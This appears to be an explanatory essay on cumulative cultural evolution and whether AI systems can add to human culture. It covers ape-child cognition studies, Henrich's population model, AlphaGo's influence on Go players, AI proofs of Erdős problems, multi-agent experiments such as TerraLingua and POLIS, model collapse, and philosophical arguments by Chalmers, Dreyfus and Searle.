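*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues, 2007) tested whether humans are simply cleverer than other apes, in which case small children should outdo apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. The study compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The researchers chose children who could talk but were years away from school, so that reading and arithmetic lessons could not explain the results.

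Each child and ape spent three to five hours on the same set of tasks. The physical tasks involved space, quantities, and cause and effect. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone could see or was trying to do. The table gives the share of correct responses, with a few of the 16 tasks as examples.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
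|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, but they did about twice as well on the social ones. Tomasello and Moll (2010) take this as evidence against the idea that humans just have more general brainpower.

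The social average depends heavily on one task. It gives equal weight to learning from demonstrations, communication and understanding other minds, but learning from demonstrations was tested with only three trials. The gap on those trials accounts for about two-thirds of the children's overall lead over chimpanzees. Without them, the children would have scored about 69% and the chimpanzees about 49%. The children would still have a clear lead, but the largest difference is in copying, the skill that matters most for the cultural theory.

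Humans designed and ran all the tests, which may have favored the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether apes dealt with humans or with their own species. They take more seriously the possibility that humans are generally better at understanding causes they can't see, including other people's intentions. This would fit the finding that the children also did better than the apes on some tasks about physical causes, such as the one with the noise.

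Social skill isn't enough for cumulative culture either. Herrmann and colleagues point out that pet dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, and dogs have not built up a culture of their own.

### How a group can lose a skill

If people rely on copying, a group's skills should depend on how many people there are to copy from. Henrich (2004) modeled this mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In his model, a group has *N* learners who differ in some skill, such as making fishing nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker.

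Most fail to match her. A typical copy falls short of her level by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are hard to pick up. But the copies vary, by an amount that depends on β, and now and then a lucky mistake or an experiment produces someone better than she was. Henrich assumed that the copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The average copy is then α − 0.577β below the best net-maker. The best of *N* people is, on average, β ln *N* above the group's average. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

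Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The group improves if *N* exceeds e<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup> and gets worse if *N* is smaller. For a hard skill with α = 8 and β = 1, the critical size is about 1,670 learners. With 4,000 learners, the best learner is about 8.3 points above average and the average copy loses 7.4, so the group gains 0.9 points. With 1,000 learners, the best learner is 6.9 points above average, and the group loses 0.5 points each generation. For an easier skill with α = 5, both groups would improve.

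Henrich used the formula to explain Tasmania's history. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools in Tasmania from at least 18,000 years ago, but none from the last 3,500 years or so. Stone tools, which are presumably easier to copy, improved slightly over the same period. Henrich thinks isolation left too few learners to keep up the harder skills. People in Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar climate and kept bows, nets and bone-tipped arrows, so he rejects the explanation that the cold coast made the missing tools useless. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

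Vaesen, Collard and colleagues made the main case against this account in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they found no archaeological data showing that population size directly affects how fast a society invents things, and concluded that the Tasmanian record itself does not fit the model. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that the critics had misunderstood the work and ignored much of the evidence.

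*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* describes an objection by Bentley and O'Brien that the model's result may depend on using the Gumbel curve and on assuming that everyone copies the very best learner. With Henrich's Gumbel curve, going from 1,000 to 4,000 learners raises the expected level of the best one by about 1.1 standard deviations. With an ordinary bell curve, the increase is only about 0.4, so extra people help much less.

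Tests on living people have given mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding societies and found that larger societies had more numerous and more complex tools. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), groups of different sizes built paper planes over several "generations", and the smaller groups improved most. The idea that copying loses information and that variation can make up for it is sound, but researchers still dispute how much population size alone helps.

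When a model's weights are copied, α in the formula is zero because nothing is lost, and β is zero because identical copies don't vary, so the skill never changes. Similarly, a model that copied human culture perfectly would preserve it but not improve it, leaving aside what groups of AI systems might build up among themselves.

### Is an LLM more like a library or a mind?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare LLMs in general to something close to a library. They think a large model is a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and they argue that it is a basic mistake to discuss large models as intelligent agents. Pixel Envy's *Large A.I. Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* quotes their list of earlier technologies of this kind: writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative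 democracies.

Cosma Shalizi, one of the four, writes on his website that an idea passing from one mind to another always takes some outside form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration (Shalizi, 2025). A cultural technology such as printing changes that step, and he therefore sees LLMs as a new form of information retrieval. He and Henry Farrell still held this view after AI agents had become common. In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), they call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

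Their account fits the idea that LLMs get their grounding from the people who wrote their training text. It also suggests better questions about AI's effects. Historians of print ask who could publish and what readers came to believe, and researchers can ask the same about chatbots without deciding whether they think.

But something can be both a cultural technology and an agent. A schoolteacher passes on other people's discoveries and can also make her own. Showing that LLMs transmit culture doesn't show that they can do nothing else. The account is also most convincing for models trained only to predict text, and less so for those also trained with reinforcement learning.

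### A new use for a teapot

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has tested the limits of transmission with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), they distinguish imitation, which extracts knowledge other people already have, from innovation, which discovers something new about the world. They see LLMs as a useful tool for telling the two apart. For example, if a model trained on text can write grammatical sentences, then imitation must be enough to learn grammar.

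Their experiment on innovation used everyday objects. Suppose someone wants to draw a circle without a compass and has only a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The ruler is the object most people associate with a compass, but it is little use for drawing a circle. The person could instead trace around the teapot's round base, even though teapots have nothing to do with drawing. The researchers asked which object went best with the compass and which one could be used to draw the circle.

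Children aged three to seven and adults usually answered both questions well. The LLMs came fairly close to people on the association question but did worse at finding the new use. The researchers tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an older one), an early version of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's FLAN-T5. GPT-4 came closest to people, and the oldest OpenAI model hardly ever chose the useful object.

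Such a large gap between successive models from one company is a reason to doubt that the weakness is permanent. The comparison was also slightly uneven, since the children could see the objects and the LLMs only read about them. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. A proper repeat with newer models would need new objects and problems, because those models may have trained on published papers that mention the teapot. GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games suggests that current models can discover new things through trial and error, at least when the rules are simple and fixed.

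### What Go players learned from machines

The board game Go gives the clearest case of a machine adding to human culture. People have played Go for thousands of years and handed down a large body of advice about good moves. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move.

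A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, without any advice passed down by people. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts its Elo rating at 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. At those ratings, a human champion could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

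Players soon began to study with programs of this kind. *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and others, which found that the quality of human moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program became available, and then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

Shin and others found that players with access to the program improved significantly, while Korean players doing army service, who had no access, did not. This is good evidence that the program caused the improvement, rather than something else at the time. In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues also found that human players made more new moves after these programs appeared, and that this increase in novelty was associated with better decisions.

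However, many of the moves that were new to people were not new to the machines. *Hybrid social learning* reports that human moves have matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and suggests that people are copying the program's solutions. In terms of Henrich's formula, players have found a far better model to copy, but if they all copy the same one, they will vary less and leave fewer lucky mistakes for others to build on.

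A player who copies an AI's move may know that it is good without understanding when a similar move would be bad. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes an attempt to address this problem by finding ideas that the game-playing program AlphaZero uses and people lack, so that people can learn them.

Farrell and colleagues could fairly object that AlphaGo Zero is not the kind of large model they wrote about. It played only one game, whose rules determine the winner. LLMs that produce something new are a harder test of their thesis.

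### Solving open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for new contributions from AI, because experts keep lists of unsolved problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains a website that records which are still open.

OpenAI made its first big claim about these problems in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, one of its vice-presidents, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, GPT-5 had actually found solutions that other people had already published. It was passing on existing knowledge, which is still useful work.

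In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square with sides one unit long give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles of the same side length, joined along one side, give five. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n*<sup>1.01</sup> or any other fixed power above 1. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had led to solutions to other important problems, so others could build on the result, as Tomasello's ratchet requires.

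On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. Three of them solved Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each result as either a solution to a long-standing problem or substantial progress on one. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

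Outsiders can check part of this work by computer. OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a language for writing out every step of a proof so that a small program can check that each one follows. But someone still has to make sure that the Lean statement matches the original problem. If a conjecture is about positive whole numbers and the Lean version accidentally allows zero, a "disproof" might work only for zero and leave the real question open. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point and adds that a mathematician also has to judge whether a result matters. As of 2 August, none of the ten had been through peer review.

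A list of successes also leaves out the failures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems. OpenAI did not disclose how many there were, how much help people gave the model or what the failed attempts cost.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) dealt with this by fixing the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on his website for their interest and difficulty. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

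That is a low score, though most professional mathematicians would be proud to solve two of these problems. The result is also better evidence of originality than OpenAI's own list, because all 68 problems were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the test, reports that no model it has evaluated was trained on data recent enough to include any of the solutions. By late October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, but people found some of those solutions without AI, so the count is not a score for Astra.

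At least in mathematics, LLMs have begun to add to human culture as well as pass it on. Astra depended on centuries of published mathematics, as defenders of the library comparison can point out, but so did Noga Alon. If building on other people's work disqualified a result, no human mathematician would have contributed anything either. The library comparison also fails because a library can't put a proof together, even if it holds every theorem the proof needs.

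### Two rejected papers

Mathematics is unusually convenient for AI because someone else has already posed the question and a program can check the answer. Most research has neither advantage. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research of this kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got each question, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and additional credit for experiments. It could use the web but couldn't look up the answer, because the papers weren't public. The original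 researchers then graded its paper as they would any submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also sensible, and similar to the human researchers' first ideas.

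The agents struggled when they had to test their ideas. They tried their most ambitious ideas first, on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them as soon as the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed, which one of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their budget for running the model.

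These failures fit the cultural-technology account fairly well. The agents did well at work that resembled what thousands of people had done and written about before, but poorly at judging whether their own results were any good. But two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own ideas about how to answer the questions and were co-authors of the study. The researchers also didn't give another person the same question and six days, so the experiment doesn't show how a capable graduate student would have done. NeurIPS is also hard to get into, and its decisions are rather unpredictable. When its organisers had two committees judge the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

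The team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5.

The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again with a better experiment. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in training, much as they already use proof software. Kirgis and colleagues could not determine whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

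## Can groups of AI systems build up knowledge of their own?

Each agent whose paper the graders rejected worked on it for six days, and then the project ended. No other agent read its notes, discarded the failed ideas and continued the work. Human researchers routinely continue each other's work this way, often without ever meeting.

If a group of AI systems could do the same, it might build up knowledge that people had never given it. Suppose several agents plan routes for a delivery firm. One of them would have to try something new, such as a program that avoids roads near schools in the morning. Others would have to learn it, and the routes would have to get shorter. Then an agent would have to improve that program, and so on, until the routes were better than any one agent could have found alone. A fair test would compare ten agents working for a day with one agent working for ten days,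 because ten agents can make more attempts in a day than one can.

### Do agents on Moltbook learn from one another?

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) counts about 2.6 million registered agents and tests whether taking part changed what they wrote.

An agent that posts about both cryptocurrency and philosophy might find that only its philosophy posts attract votes. If it learned from this, it would write more philosophy. Li and colleagues turned each post into an embedding, so that posts on similar subjects were close together, and split each agent's posts into batches of ten. They then compared each batch with the next:

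progress = (*U*<sub>next</sub> − *U*<sub>now</sub>) − (*P*<sub>next</sub> − *P*<sub>now</sub>)

*P*<sub>now</sub> and *P*<sub>next</sub> are the distances of the current and next batches from the three most popular posts in the current batch. *U*<sub>now</sub> and *U*<sub>next</sub> are their distances from its three least popular posts. If the next batch is 0.04 further from the unpopular posts and 0.05 closer to the popular ones, progress is 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. On Moltbook, the progress values centred on zero, and they looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

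Commenting on another agent's post did not, on average, make an agent's later posts more similar to it either. The researchers compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting with the 20 it wrote afterwards.

The software that runs the agents may explain this. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 47,379 agents over 23 days and inspected OpenClaw, which runs most agents on Moltbook. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to four hours, shows it some posts and lets it respond. The agent then loses what it has read unless it writes a note. Posts are also a tiny part of an agent's input. For the one agent examined in detail, about 25,300 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and other material came first, so a typical 200-token post made up less than 1% of the total. Ideas also had little chance to develop in discussion, since nearly 95% of comments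 replied to the original post rather than to another comment.

*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found more signs of social influence. Agents posted more after one of their posts won many votes. They also adopted the habits of the community they posted in, and objected when others broke its norms. These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Li and colleagues, who tested whether agents moved towards their own popular posts or posts they had commented on. An agent can post more often, or follow a community's habits, without moving towards either kind of post.

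None of this amounts to building up knowledge. Moltbook gives its agents no shared task, so they have no result to improve. The agents forget because of how OpenClaw handles memory, not because of a limit on what LLMs can do. Agents that saved more of what they read might learn more from one another.

### Notes that outlive their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world that gives agents a reason to learn and a way to leave knowledge behind. Twenty agents, all running the same mid-sized LLM, start on a 50-by-50 grid. They use up energy and have to find food to replace it. They die when their energy runs out or after 100 steps. They can also talk, give or steal energy, and produce offspring. Each agent sees only nearby squares and carries a short written memory from one step to the next.

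Agents can leave artifacts, short texts that stay on the grid. One agent wrote "Food is at (6,6)". Others can read, change, carry away or destroy an artifact, even after its author has died. In one run, early notes about meeting other agents led to ideas for joint projects, then to rules for sharing energy, and later to a master plan that drew on maps of where to find food. In another series of artifacts, an agent ordered everyone to report to a command hub, and about 100 steps later agents were writing manifestos calling for independence.

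The researchers ran several versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. A run ended early if all the agents died.

| Version | Average length of run, in steps | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version, with scarce food and little guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No guidance beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
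| Plentiful food, and agents see their last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents cannot read artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents instructed to be creative wrote the most, but they seldom looked for food or reproduced, so their society soon died out. Agents with plenty of food were more aggressive and more likely to defend territory, and their societies died out sooner than those with scarce food and the same view of the past.

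Artifacts built on one another most in the basic version. The longest chain, in which each artifact drew on an earlier one, averaged 175 links, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. Chains stayed short when agents could not read artifacts. An average run in the basic version lasted more than 16 full lifetimes, so agents often worked with texts by authors who had died long before. Agents with plentiful food produced about five times the share of highly novel artifacts (1.06% compared with 0.21%) but developed them less.

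The researchers conclude that LLM agents can develop cumulative culture, but only if their society survives long enough, they can read what others left, and they don't have too much to process at once. They also need some encouragement to create, but not so much that they neglect survival.

It is less clear whether this writing helped the agents, since a chain of 175 documents may or may not contain useful knowledge. Societies lasted longest when no agents could read the artifacts. The researchers suggest this may be because the agents then had less to process. The main results don't show whether later generations found food faster than earlier ones. Claude models judged which artifacts were new and which drew on earlier ones, so the chains also depend on those models' judgement.

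### Learning a code from stronger agents

*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can learn something from others that it could not have invented on its own. In its game, two agents treat a sick alien. One sees the symptoms and the other has the treatment manual, and every character they send takes one second of their limited time. Pairs of strong models invented codes to save time. GPT-5.4, for instance, shortened a long instruction about playing a gentle tone to "@L12gA". Llama-3.3-70B, an older and weaker model, never invented a code.

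The researchers then replaced one agent in pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with Llama. Llama could see up to ten earlier rounds of messages and actions, but not the discussions in which the original agents had agreed on their code. On average, it did much worse than stronger models given the same role, but its success rate rose with the number of rounds it had seen, and it did fairly well in some runs.

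Llama had therefore learned part of a code that it seemed unable to invent. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues think current LLMs already have the foundations for cumulative culture. Their experiment shows that a newcomer can learn part of the code, but not that it can improve the code and teach the better version to another model.

Some languages also spread more easily than others. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained groups of small neural networks to name objects for one another, without any human language to start from. The more the members of a group agreed on which word to use, the easier their language was to learn.

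### Small models that check one another

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes POLIS, a system that comes closer to the full cycle. It is meant to improve the mathematical reasoning of four LLMs from different developers, each with between 1 and 4 billion weights.

A generator produces new problems, and the system makes them harder as the models solve more of them. Each model proposes a solution on its own. All the other models then check it, and a single rejection rules it out. If several solutions to a problem survive, the models judge their quality, including clarity, and the best one goes into a shared store. Once the store has gained 1,024 checked solutions, every model trains on them and the cycle starts again.

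Requiring every checker to agree can make the store much more accurate. Suppose half of the proposed solutions are right, and each checker accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. If three checkers make their mistakes independently, all three will accept 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the right solutions but only 0.3³ ≈ 3% of the wrong ones, so about 96% of the accepted solutions will be right. If the three always made the same mistakes, they would be no better than one checker, and only 75% of the accepted solutions would be right.

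Zhuang gave the models two sets of competition mathematics problems, one set of school mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows average scores across the four tests.

| Model | Before training | Best method without a group | POLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6% | 44.5% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0% | 49.4% | 55.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5% | 51.9% | 55.3% |
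| Gemma3-4B | 51.8% | 55.6% | 60.6% |

The models gained between 8.8 and 18.9 points. (The paper gives the smallest model's average POLIS score as 47.4%, but its four scores average 48.6%. The range is the same either way.) The strongest model improved too, so the others were not just catching up with it. But models can also improve without a group, for example by training on their own solutions. POLIS beat the best of these methods by 2.9 to 6.5 points, which is a better estimate of what the group added. That estimate may still be too high, because Zhuang does not say whether each method used the same amount of computing power.

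Peer checking mattered most. When Zhuang removed it, the average across the four models fell from 54.8% to 37.8%. Training on one another's unchecked work therefore left the models worse than before any training, when they averaged 41.5%. Removing the training step lowered the average to 45.5%, and removing the shared store lowered it to 49.6%. The models therefore benefited more from changing their weights than from keeping a record of past solutions, as Sutton would expect.

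In POLIS, models produced solutions, learned from one another and got better over repeated rounds. But the improvement levelled off, and the experiment doesn't show whether new members or different problems would have restarted it. The study was also small, had a single author and used models far weaker than today's best. Mathematics suits the method because most problems have a definite answer, whereas four models checking a business plan might all approve the same bad idea.

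### When models train on their own output

When models train on unchecked text that they or earlier models wrote, their output can also become gradually worse and less varied, which is called model collapse.

Suppose a model learns from 100 letters, of which 90 begin with "Hello", nine with "Good morning" and one with "Salutations". It learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new letters to train the next model. The chance that none of them begins with "Salutations" is 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37%. If that happens, the next model can't learn the greeting or pass it on, so it is lost for good. The chance of losing it within ten rounds is more than 80%. Many developers also set their models to favour likely words, which makes rare ones disappear faster.

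In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) followed this process for ten generations with two LLMs with 7 billion weights each. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on them. Because training restarted from the original weights each time, any damage had to come from the text.

The researchers measured several features of the text, including whether sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For example, "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" both name the giver, the gift and the recipient in the same order. Repeated copying made the language more regular at first, raising the score for this consistency to 0.47 by the third generation, but the score then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the researchers began with text that was already as regular as they could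 make it, the score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

They then threw out 30% of the passages in each generation. The language stayed consistent when they removed the worst passages, but not when they removed passages at random. To identify the worst, another LLM judged whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary could preserve its meaning. This fits the POLIS result, where the models also needed a filter that kept useful output.

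Keeping the original human text in the training data also helps. If every new model in the greeting example also trains on the first 100 letters, "Salutations" will always be in its training data. A reliable outside check can prevent errors from building up too, as proof software did for AlphaProof.

But checking for errors does not by itself preserve variety. If a system has five different correct proofs of a theorem and stores only the clearest, it loses the other four methods, one of which might have helped solve a harder problem later. POLIS chooses solutions similarly, and Zhuang warns that training every model on the same stored solutions could make the models more alike.

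### Sharing weights instead of words

These groups all passed on knowledge through messages or other outputs. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, argues that identical copies of a digital system can share knowledge far faster by each learning from different data and then averaging the changes to their weights.

Suppose two copies of a network predict how many days a parcel will take by multiplying its distance, in hundreds of kilometres, by one weight. The weight starts at 1. Copy A sees a parcel take three days to travel 100 kilometres. It had predicted one day, and training raises its weight by a tenth of the error, or 0.2. Copy B sees another parcel take two days over the same distance, so its weight goes up by 0.1. The copies then both apply the average change:

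1 + (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 1.15

Each copy has now learned from a parcel it never saw. A single network trained on both parcels together would have ended up with the same weight. Developers already train large models in a similar way, by giving different text to copies on many computer chips and combining the changes.

People can't copy the connections in one brain into another. They have to put what they know into words, which Hinton estimates conveys only a few bits per second. A network with 4 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 64 billion bits, and someone speaking at 10 bits per second would need about 200 years of nonstop talking to convey them. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because many of the bits in a network add little to what it can do, and a listener who already knows a subject can learn a lot from one sentence. Even so, copies of a network can share small adjustments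 to billions of weights, including adjustments that nobody could put into words.

The copies have to match, though. Two networks that learned separately might both take account of distance and weather, but the weight that handles distance in one could handle weather in the other. Averaging their weights could then ruin both skills. The four models in POLIS have different numbers of weights, so they could not use this method and had to learn from one another's written solutions. Copies that start out identical can also stop matching if they train separately for too long. Once developers freeze the weights, the copies that customers use have no changes to share.

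### When every copy has the same idea

Identical copies are also less likely than varied agents to discover something new. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of finding a solution. If ten agents explore independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%. If all ten always try the same thing, the chance stays at 10%. In Henrich's model of group size, extra learners help only because they vary.

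In practice, copies of an LLM are somewhere between these extremes. They choose their words partly at random, and developers can give them different data, instructions or tools. But they share their training and tend to have the same blind spots, so they are also poor at checking one another's work. In Zhuang's experiments, a mixed group improved faster than groups of similar-sized models and levelled off at a higher score.

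How agents are connected can matter too. *TerraLingua* cites research in which groups of LLMs innovated most when each agent had links to only some of the others. One likely reason is that separate parts of the group have time to develop different ideas before they compare them. But ideas also have to spread between agents. Li and colleagues found that posts on Moltbook stayed varied, but the agents there had almost no influence on one another, so a good idea from one did little for the rest.

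Developers who want copies to share their weights therefore face a trade-off. Copies that average their changes after every step remain nearly identical and have little chance to try different approaches. Copies that train separately for months may develop different ideas, but averaging their weights could then do more harm than good. They could still exchange proofs, programs or written explanations, as people do, but other systems or people would have to check this work.

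## Could human-level AI be impossible in principle?

Developers might be able to stop agents from forgetting what they read and copies from sharing blind spots. But some philosophers and scientists think human intelligence has some feature that no computer could reproduce, however well designed.

The main argument on the other side starts from the brain, a physical object that already produces human intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a careful version in *The Singularity*. Leaving out his predictions about timing, it has three premises:

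1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI, by which Chalmers means a system at least as intelligent as a human.

It follows that there will be AI unless a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents it. Chalmers uses "emulating a brain" to mean simulating its internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. The argument doesn't require developers to build AI this way, because human-level AI is possible if even one method could succeed.

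Critics reject different premises. The philosopher John Lucas rejected the first because he thought no machine could be a complete model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but rejects the second premise, denying that a computer could emulate the brain. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) also rejects the second premise, on the grounds that nobody could obtain a good enough model of a brain. John Searle could accept the first two premises and reject the third, if being intelligent requires understanding. Hubert Dreyfus attacked one way of building AI, and François Chollet doubts predictions about how far AI could surpass people, but neither directly disputes any of the premises.

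In practice, emulating a human brain is a long way off. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the connections among about 139,000 neurons in a fruit fly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a map of connections leaves out much of what each one does.

### Skills that nobody can write down

When Dreyfus wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), most researchers were trying to build AI from explicit rules. He thought skilled people mostly don't follow rules. A learner driver might change gear at a speed her instructor gave her. An experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine, the slope and the traffic, and couldn't list everything she takes into account.

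Adding more rules does not solve the problem, because each rule has exceptions. A driver should stop at a red light, but perhaps not if an ambulance is behind her, and a rule about ambulances would need exceptions too. Dreyfus argued that people recognise the exceptions because they have bodies, needs and long experience of the human world.

Dreyfus was largely right about handwritten rules, but neural networks don't need them. Nobody wrote down how Figure's robot should move its fingers to fold a towel. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus considered neural networks but doubted that they would generalise as people do without humanlike bodies, needs and desires. LLMs are evidence against much of that prediction, because they can usually pick out what matters in an unfamiliar request even though they have no bodies. Robots' trouble with fine finger movements and unfamiliar homes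 fits his prediction better.

Dreyfus's argument is mainly about behaviour. It does not rule out a robot that grew up among people, because such a robot would have much of what he thought computers lacked. He also did not claim that simulating the physics of the brain was impossible in principle, though he thought it would take far too much computation.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argues that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program, he argues, also just manipulates symbols by their shape.

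According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that he would have access to any understanding his brain produced. If he could carry out such a program in his head, he might be supporting a second mind whose thoughts he didn't share.

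Intuitions about a system this large are also hard to trust. LLaMA3-70B needs about 140 billion additions and multiplications for each word fragment it writes. A person doing one per second would take more than 4,000 years to produce a single fragment.

The robot reply gives the program a body with cameras and arms, so that its symbols are linked to real things, as Harnad's grounding problem requires. Searle replies that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. He wouldn't know that they came from a camera, or that some of the symbols he sent out moved an arm. If Searle is right, even a robot with a job and friends wouldn't have a mind just because it ran a program. His argument doesn't rule out every artificial mind, because he thought a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

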